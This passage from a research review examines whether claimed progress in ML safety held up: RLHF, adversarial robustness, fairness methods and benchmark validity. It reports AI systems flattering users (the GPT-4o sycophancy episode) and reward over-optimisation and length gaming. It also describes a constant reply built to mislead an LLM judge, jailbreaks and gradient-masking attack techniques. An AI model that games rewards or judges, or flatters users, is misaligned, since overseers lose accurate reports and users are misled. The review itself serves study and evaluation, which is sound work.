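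In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked for the same bias in reward models. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

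They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. They also proved that optimising for a reward makes any behaviour more common if it tends to come with higher reward in the starting model's answers, at least when the optimisation is weak.

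For most of the questions, the reward favoured the truthful answer, so preference training doesn't always teach flattery. But the model was more sycophantic overall after PPO than before it. Given the mathematics, it is hard to dismiss this as a bug in one company's training, because the reward model may be correctly predicting what people like.

Preference training barely changes some other faults. Barnhart and colleagues measured which personality traits and jobs their models associated with speakers of African American English. DPO, ORPO and a reinforcement learning method all left these hidden associations mostly unchanged, even though the training data included people's judgements about harm.

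### What preference training achieved

Defenders of RLHF can point to what it did for GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's two main training stages took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

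The gains in safety were smaller. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes. Training a model to follow instructions better also makes it better at following harmful ones, unless raters teach it to refuse.

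Developers later trained models to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic's public data include comparisons about harm as well as helpfulness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes RLHF in other ways but credits it with reducing harmful outputs. However, Casper and colleagues cite many jailbreaks that got past this protection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates "safety alignment", which covers refusing malicious requests and resisting attacks, from "preference alignment", which covers matters such as writing style.

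Researchers have also built other safety methods on RLHF. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI companies use RLHF, and the improvements the paper examines build on it. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model compares answers using written principles, which reduces the need for human raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which makes helpfulness and harmlessness separate objectives so that engineers can control the trade-off between them.

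Ouyang and colleagues also hoped that RLHF would become part of later methods for supervising systems more capable than people. They cite work on summarising whole books, where raters can't easily check the result. But they conceded that their work on existing models didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. There is a strong case that RLHF is a useful tool, but a much weaker one that it solves the original problem, and its inventors didn't claim that it does.

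### A score that also measures what sells

Preference learning came from a worry about goals that nobody can write down, and it is closer to that worry than robust accuracy or group fairness metrics are to theirs. Robust accuracy fixes in advance which changes to a picture count, and a group fairness metric fixes which statistic must be equal across groups. The Bradley-Terry formula lets raters decide what makes one answer better than another, so they can reward honesty, politeness or refusal without anyone defining these things.

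However, the formula doesn't cover the situations that risk-focused researchers fear most. It doesn't help when a system's work is too difficult for people to judge, and it can't guarantee what a model will do in new circumstances. Casper and colleagues list the latter as another fundamental problem, because a model can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received was correct.

Companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to use preference training, because it makes a product that customers like better, while adversarial training and fairness constraints usually lower ordinary accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. They saw this as good for safety, because companies may not adopt a method that makes their models less useful.

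This means that a researcher who wants to prevent harm and one who wants a better chatbot can run the same experiment and report the same win rate. The score also reflects whatever customers happen to like. Ouyang and colleagues, whose prompts came from OpenAI's customers, warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, whether or not they benefit.

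OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar conflict in ChatGPT in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version generally did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

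OpenAI began withdrawing the release three days after completing it. The company thinks the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over such problems even when users' ratings are good.

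## What happened when reported progress was tested again

Each boom gave researchers a score to improve, and others later checked whether the reported improvements were real. Sometimes the original test was faulty and the true score was much lower. Sometimes the score was correct but measured something of little importance. In other cases the score was correct and relevant but had stopped rising. A stronger test can fix only the first of these problems. Most of the re-tests date from 2018 to 2024 and describe the methods of that time.

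### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's loss. If a defence leaves the model without a useful gradient, these attacks fail, even though small changes that would fool the model still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model classifies the image. Moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.44 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But moving the pixel to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, and enough changes like this can still alter the label.

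Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested all nine defences accepted that year that claimed, without a proof, to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven depended on unusable gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the defenders' own limits on changes to the input. Used on their own, four of the six had 0% accuracy under the new attacks, and the other two had 5% and 9%.

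The attacks were fairly simple. When a defence contained a step such as rounding, the team applied the step to get the model's answer but ignored it when calculating the gradient. When a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to the figure originally reported.

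Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that anyone could check, such as an attack that sometimes fails even when it can change an image without limit, or an attack with many steps that does worse than one with a single step. They posted their results in February 2018, before the conference met.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had faced an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by early 2020. They wanted to know whether these better tests had led to better defences.

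They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a distinct idea, and reported the results for all of them. They broke all thirteen, and most added no robustness. The sample wasn't random, so we can't infer from it what share of all published defences would fail, but each of the thirteen had passed expert review.

The team needed no new techniques. In many cases the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so that even a perfect search might not have found an image that fooled the model. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and produced a model less robust than adversarial training alone would have. The developers of twelve of the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth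 did not reply.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected the answer to be a clear yes, but found that defences were still failing in the same way as before. He suggested three causes. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Each big conference was receiving fifty to a hundred papers on defences, too many for the few qualified reviewers. And someone who spends six months on a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with nothing to publish.

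### A defence that failed four times

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defence called SABRE, which filters an image before classifying it. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photographs, from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the reported results were impossible. In one test, the attacker could change each pixel by half of its full range, enough to turn every image the same solid grey, yet SABRE reportedly still classified about 93% of images correctly. In a test on spoken commands, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to as much as 96% with one.

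The cause was gradient masking again. The test code replaced SABRE's real gradient with a much less useful estimate. Carlini changed the one line responsible, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The developers then released three more versions, and he broke each by changing a single line.

The last break became well known because it required adding only one character. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on the fourth version, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested the attack was moving in the wrong direction. He put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. He later demonstrated the break in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, where the model labelled 92% of images correctly without an attack and about 5% under the changed attack.

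SABRE's developers replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean the strongest of several existing attacks, and that designing a new one was outside the scope of their paper. They also argued that accuracy could rise under attack, because ordinary images contain noise and SABRE removes more of it when it detects an attack. But their first reply amounts to conceding the main point, since a defence that resists only existing attacks offers little protection against someone who has read about it.

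The paper shows that reviewers at a leading conference could still miss errors that a published checklist would have caught. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist he had helped write, along with images of the relevant passages, and it identified both impossible results. This is only one bad paper, so it doesn't show that most defences are as weak as the one it proposed.

### A standard attack and a public leaderboard

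*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test designed not to depend on the defender's skill or motivation. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training. They begin with large steps and halve them when progress slows. The usual gradient can shrink to zero when the model is extremely confident, so one of the two uses a loss that still gives a useful gradient in that case. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

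Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. They also tested nine models with random components, and all nine scored lower than reported.

The errors were large enough to change which defences looked best. The two highest published scores on the standard CIFAR-10 test were 68.7% and 66.9%, and AutoAttack reduced them to 36.5% and 26.9%. The older network from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so it was better than both.

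Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, around AutoAttack. Because researchers might learn to beat one fixed test, the leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and flags scores that look unreliable. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had broken shows why these additions were necessary. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a longer run of some of the same attacks reduced it to 7.4%.

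AutoAttack has continued to miss some weak defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence that had scored well against AutoAttack and again found gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody could fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues tried to have language models do this work. Their best agent broke 75% of simplified defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

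Another criticism is that AutoAttack, though a sound test, measures the wrong thing. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) showed that even simple detectors could recognise almost all of the images AutoAttack produces at the standard limit. A real system with such a detector could reject them, which is a good reason to doubt that the benchmark resembles real attacks. The result is only a weak reason to rely on detectors, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would.

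### Has robust accuracy levelled off?

RobustBench applies the same minimum test to every model, so its scores can be compared across years. The table gives the best new CIFAR-10 result for each year in which a paper appeared, under the standard limit of 8/255. It uses the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

| Year | Best new result |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
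| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 75.0% (not on the leaderboard) |

As of April 2026, RobustBench listed no CIFAR-10 result newer than 2024. The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. They ran AutoAttack themselves, on a different type of network from those with the earlier records.

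Progress has slowed sharply but hasn't stopped. The record rose by 22 points in the two years to 2020 and by only 9 points in the next five. It hardly moved between 2020 and 2022. Carlini called this a plateau in his talk, which was accurate for those two years. Researchers then began to train on much larger sets of artificial images, and the record rose again. The 2023 network used 50 million such images, and the 2024 network 300 million.

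Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who set the 2024 record and predicted the ceiling near 90%, also tested people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would also score only about 90% on the full test.

People fall short of a perfect score because some of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels. One attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". Goodfellow had said that the limit on pixel changes was meant to keep the original labels correct. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it failed to do so for about 10% of the images. The study of human judgments was small, so the exact figure is uncertain. The best network is about 25 points below a perfect score, but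 if the estimate is roughly right, it is about 15 points below people.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images on average, and the gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match. Papers on defences rarely report this comparison, so a company that reads one can't tell how many more mistakes the robust model would make in everyday use.

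However, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk. The network from Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.1% of these images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the 2024 record holder and 95.8% for the 2025 one. The newest networks are therefore better on both altered and unaltered images. Ordinary networks have reached 99.5% on unaltered images.

### New fairness methods against an old one

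Hundreds of papers offered methods meant to improve on the separate cutoffs for each group that Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed in 2016. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues gave an early warning in *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning* (2018). They ran several methods on the same data and found that the results changed noticeably when they changed only which records were used for training and which for testing, so a method that did better than another on one split could do worse on a different one.

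Cruz and Hardt made a much larger comparison in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They trained and evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets, mostly from US census surveys. At the same gap in error rates between groups, no newer method they could run was more accurate than the best models with adjusted cutoffs.

They trace the earlier claims of progress to two mistakes. Researchers had often applied the cutoff method to a weaker model than the one behind their own method, so a better model could look like a better way to achieve fairness. Researchers had also compared methods that allowed different gaps between groups. Suppose a new method reaches 84% accuracy with a gap of five points, while the old one reaches 82% with no gap. The new method seems more accurate, but the old one might also reach 84% if it were allowed the same gap.

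Cruz and Hardt removed both problems with a step they call unprocessing. They took each finished model, including those trained to be fair, and chose new cutoffs for each group to maximize its accuracy, with no fairness requirement. This showed how good the underlying model was. They could then apply the old method to the best of these models and compare all the methods at every size of gap.

Hardt was re-testing his own invention, so a reader might suspect bias. The design reduces this concern because anyone can repeat the comparison with other methods. The old method also can't always be used, because it requires each person's group at the moment of decision, and the law may forbid an employer or a bank to use that information.

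A later study by another team, *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It varied the settings used to train several bias-reduction methods and found that most performed about equally well once each had been tuned, so the choice of settings could decide which one appeared best. Many of these methods did reduce the gap between groups, unlike the broken image defences, but the claim that they did so better than earlier methods did not hold up.

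### Old data in fairness research

A careful comparison is of little use if the data have no connection with a real decision. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined Adult, the table of 1994 census records. The dataset's income threshold of $50,000 was high at the time. About 76% of the population earned less, as did close to 90% of Black people and close to 90% of women. A model could therefore be very accurate for those groups by predicting an income below the threshold for everyone.

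The team rebuilt the data from the census sources with exact incomes and tried other thresholds. Both the gaps between groups and the apparent effect of fairness methods changed a lot with the threshold. A conclusion drawn from Adult might therefore hold at the dataset's $50,000 threshold, which nobody had chosen for its relevance to fairness, but fail at $30,000.

They also built replacement datasets from newer census surveys, covering topics such as employment and health insurance in every US state. A model with equal error rates across groups in one state often had unequal rates in another. Cruz and Hardt used these newer data for their comparison, so the criticism led to better tests.

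*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that data like the COMPAS dataset contain many measurement errors and also reflect the choices of police, prosecutors and judges. For example, someone who stays in jail before trial has less opportunity to be arrested again, so the outcome depends partly on the decision that the score was meant to inform. A method can equalise error rates on such data without making any court fairer, and better tuning can't fix this because the test measures the wrong quantity.

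Researchers were slow to give up familiar data. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a version of the German Credit dataset that corrected errors in its published codes. Yet the eight papers on sex discrimination that Fabris and colleagues list all appeared in the next two years.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Researchers found over-optimisation, the most important measurement problem in preference training, before the boom started. When OpenAI trained models to summarise text in 2020, further training beyond a certain point raised the reward while people liked the summaries less.

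Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then either trained a model to score well on the smaller ones or selected the answers that did. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

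When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple formula fitted the gold reward $R$:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. At small distances the first term dominates and quality improves. The second term grows with the square of $d$, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and then falls.

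If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for instance, quality would peak at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At a distance of 5, quality would be back at its starting level. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the peak higher and moved it further out, but did not remove it.

The experiment shows that a paper reporting only the training reward can present a worse model as a better one. The gold reward was itself a model, so the experiment doesn't show exactly when people would start to notice a decline.

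DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that performance rises and then falls in the same way for DPO and its relatives, in every variant they used. Raheja and Pochhi offer a partial explanation. DPO's formula builds in the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this guarantees the right balance only at the ideal solution, and nothing enforces that balance during training.

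### The reward for longer answers

A preference for longer answers is the best-known reward-model error that training can exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on three public preference datasets and found that longer answers tended to receive higher rewards. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF in their tests.

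People may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which can contain more useful detail. But given this result, a higher win rate doesn't show that a model has learned anything about what people want beyond length.

The benchmarks also favored longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular test of preference methods, asks a language model to compare a system's answers with those of a reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the reference model itself to be brief or wordy. Its win rate was 22.9% when brief and 64.3% when wordy.

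They corrected this by estimating how much of the judge's choice was due to length, then calculating the win rate as if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected scores also agreed better with people's votes on a public leaderboard, and many later papers on preference training reported these scores.

That correction left other flaws. Later in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program giving every question the same reply, containing text designed to mislead the judge, could win 86.5% of comparisons on the corrected test. No honest researcher would submit such a program, but the experiment shows how poorly the score can reflect the quality of an answer. It's the nearest equivalent in this field to the broken image defences, except that the weak point was the test and not the method.

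### DPO and its variants under equal conditions

Small differences in tuning can matter more than the choice of method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO appeared in May 2023 but became popular only after researchers found suitable data and learned to use surprisingly low learning rates, which keep the adjustments at each training step very small. The first widely noticed model trained with DPO came out that October. Anyone who compared DPO with another method in the summer of 2023 might have concluded that it didn't work.

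In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated some of these influences by changing one part of the training at a time. Better preference data improved some scores by up to 8%. Replacing DPO with PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, gained at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% on general tasks. Most of the papers on new variants were therefore about the algorithm, which had a smaller effect than the data.

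*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) compared DPO with many related methods under the same conditions. At first, one-stage methods such as ORPO did worse than two-stage methods. The researchers then gave ORPO and a similar method a separate imitation stage and a setting for the strength of preference training, both of which DPO has. ORPO's AlpacaEval score rose by 3.5 points and the other method's by 8.3, which brought both level with DPO.

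It still mattered whether a method compares two answers directly or scores each one separately, but the exact form of the loss mattered much less. This fits Raheja and Pochhi's theoretical argument that many of the variants are versions of a single formula. It also resembles Cruz and Hardt's finding in fairness research, where apparent progress disappeared once the methods were compared on equal terms.

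Neither result proves that the variants are interchangeable. A method that needs no pairs of answers, such as KTO, can be useful when nobody has collected pairs, even if its scores are no higher. But papers usually advertised a higher win rate, and that claim has held up worst when tested again.

### Distorted leaderboards

Companies also compare their chatbots on leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Real people write the questions and judge the answers, so the test seems hard to cheat.

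Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the models are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so part of the advantage came from real differences, but visitors to the leaderboard could not tell how much.

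The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, training on the site's data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions. A developer can therefore raise its model's ranking by training it on the kinds of questions that visitors to the site ask.

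Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and replied that every developer was free to submit several versions. However, they had already admitted that the version of Llama 4 that ranked second was an experimental one tuned for conversation. When they tested the version that Meta released to the public, it ranked far lower. They then changed their rules to make such substitutions harder.

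### Why some errors took years to find

Errors in image defences came to light within months of publication, and sometimes within weeks. A small group of outsiders did much of the work, and Carlini took part in the re-tests of 2018, 2020 and 2024. So few people could work this quickly because one altered image within the agreed limit is enough to prove that a model can fail, and people only have to agree on the image's original label. Carlini said in his talk that he could check a new defence in two days. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that many of the attacks that exposed weak defences already existed when those defences were published.

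Testing a claim that one fairness method is better than another requires running both many times, with equal tuning and on agreed data, because no single counterexample can refute it. The study by Cruz and Hardt came seven years after the cutoff method. Preference researchers ran comparable checks on DPO within about two years, helped by public models and readily available data.

Leaderboards for commercial chatbots are harder to check than robustness or fairness results. An outsider can download a robust image classifier and attack it again, or retrain a fairness method on census data. But a company can withdraw a chatbot at any time, and the visitors who voted on its answers won't return to vote under better rules.

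## Whether the benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability

A model's safety score can rise simply because the model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this effect in benchmarks from all three booms. They found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined, including the most popular tests of preference alignment, correlated strongly with general ability.

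Scholl had proposed the term in *Safetywashing* (2022), a LessWrong post, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. Ren and colleagues use it for presenting work as safety research when it does no more for safety than for everything else. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, readers tend to assume that a paper from a well-known safety team is about safety. A reader of *Beware safety washing* (2023) objected that the analogy is unfair, because anyone can measure a company's emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Ren and colleagues tried to provide at least part of such a measurement for safety research.

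### How the method works

Ren and colleagues first needed one number for each model's general ability. They took 26 chat models and twelve ability tests, on subjects such as medicine, school mathematics and common sense. Four invented models and two ability tests are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Chat quality | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
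| A | 40 | 20 | −1.65 | 5.0 | 70% |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.45 | 6.5 | 40% |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | 6.0 | 60% |
| D | 80 | 70 | 2.03 | 8.0 | 50% |

The first step is to rescale the scores on each ability test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A's score of 40 in knowledge becomes −1.26, and its 20 in maths becomes −1.07.

The next step is to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models, which statisticians call the first principal component. With only two tests that rise together, both get a weight of about 0.71, so Model A's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.26 − 1.07), or −1.65. With twelve tests, the tests whose scores move most closely with the others get more weight. In the real data, this component accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models.

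The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and compare the rankings with Spearman's formula:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For chat quality, only B and C change places, so the sum of the squared differences is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. For jailbreaks, the sum is 14 and $\rho$ is −0.4. Ren and colleagues call $\rho$ the capabilities correlation and report it as a percentage. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

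To decide what counts as a high correlation, they compared scores on their ability tests and found an average correlation of 67.5% between pairs of tests. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

The 67.5% figure isn't quite a fair comparison, because a combination of twelve tests contains less noise than a single test. The twelve ability tests correlated with the capabilities score at 83% on average, and the lowest correlation was 61.5%.

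### The results for each boom

| Boom | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench | Conversations that a language model rates highly | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | Answers that visitors vote for | 62.1% |
| | AlpacaEval | Answers that a language model prefers to a reference model's | 59.9% |
| Fairness | BBQ, ambiguous questions | No stereotyped guess when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
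| | CrowS-Pairs | No preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions about people from different groups | 33.2% |
| | BBQ, clear questions | The right answer when the text gives one | 76.8% |
| Adversarial examples, text | ANLI | Right answers to questions that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | Right answers despite typos and rewording | 65.5% |
| | Three sets of jailbreaks | No help with harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
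| Adversarial examples, images | ImageNet-A | Right labels for difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| | Projected gradient descent | Right labels despite small tailored changes | −41.8% |

The preference benchmarks look much like ability tests. MT-Bench correlates with the capabilities score almost as strongly as the average ability test does, and Chatbot Arena correlates with it about as strongly as the least typical ability test. Their correlations with training compute are nearly the same, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

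The results for adversarial robustness depend on the kind of test. ANLI and AdvGLUE are static sets of questions that fooled the language models of the time. Newer models can answer many of these questions simply because they understand language better. The parts of GLUE used to build AdvGLUE already had a 61.7% correlation with general ability, so adding the attacks hardly changed what the test measured.

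Resistance to the jailbreaks and gradient attacks, which Ren and colleagues call dynamic, did not rise with ability. The image result is the most relevant to the original boom, because it uses the familiar limit of 8/255. But most of the networks in that comparison were versions of four designs with different amounts of adversarial training, so the negative correlation may largely reflect the accuracy networks lose when trained against stronger attacks. The jailbreaks also came from a ready-made collection and were not redesigned for each model. The work on image defences showed that a model that resists such attacks may still fail against an adaptive one.

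The three tests that Ren and colleagues chose as their main measures of bias have low correlations with general ability. But all three test language models, so they tell us little about the group metrics and tabular data that most work in the fairness boom dealt with. BBQ's clear questions correlate much more strongly with general ability than its ambiguous ones do. BBQ includes the clear questions to check reading comprehension, yet Google DeepMind reported results on them as evidence of safety.

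The lower figures are also uncertain because they come from only 26 models. Any correlation between about −39% and 39% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the true figure for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Two of the bias correlations changed sign when Ren and colleagues switched to base models, which have not had chat training. The correlation went from −37.3% to 30.8% for BBQ's ambiguous questions and from 28.5% to −31.6% for CrowS-Pairs.

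### What a high or low correlation means

If a safety score rises with ability, a company can usually improve it by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave the problems such scores measure to the rest of the field and work on those that larger models won't solve. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary for LessWrong readers, they add that the ideal safety technique would make more safety properties improve automatically as models become more capable.

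A low correlation with general ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found to be fairly independent of ability. Most had very low correlations with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests, which agreed closely. The others may measure several unrelated properties, or some may mostly measure noise.

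Strong negative correlations are more informative because they point to problems that may get worse as models become more capable. More capable chat models were more sycophantic (−66.8%). They also had more knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, with correlations between −81% and −88%. Ren and colleagues therefore reject the idea that greater ability makes AI safer overall, even though it improves many safety scores.

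### Objections to the inference

A property can matter for safety and still improve with ability. A model that understands instructions better should make fewer dangerous mistakes when it follows them, which makes it safer even if the improvement came from a larger training run. The correlation between benchmark scores and general ability helps predict whether a problem will shrink without special effort, but not how much harm the problem would do in the meantime.

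A LessWrong reader objected that the more capable models usually came out later, when developers had more safety techniques to apply, so safety research may have produced some of the correlation. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for that knowledge could turn positive. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

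Another reader pointed out that correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If the four invented models had scored 5.00, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.03 for chat quality, the correlation would still be 80%, but a gain of 0.03 would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The same researcher agreed that the paper should have discussed this more explicitly.

The most important limitation for preference alignment is that most papers on training methods compare versions of the same starting model, as Rafailov and colleagues did with DPO and PPO. A correlation across 26 different models therefore doesn't show that DPO's advantage came from greater general ability.

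Ren and colleagues recognise a similar limitation in their results on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but it can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. They doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They note that early work on corrupted images used scores that controlled for ability, and that later work drifted away from them. This is a good reason to distrust a company that cites a rising MT-Bench score as progress on safety, but a weaker reason to dismiss a careful comparison of training methods.

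### Newer measurements

The sample is also old. Ren and colleagues used open-weight chat models available by 2024, the smallest with half a billion parameters, and included GPT-4o only in a supplementary comparison of ability. In the largest later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They kept 48 after removing those that gave unreliable rankings or no longer separated the models.

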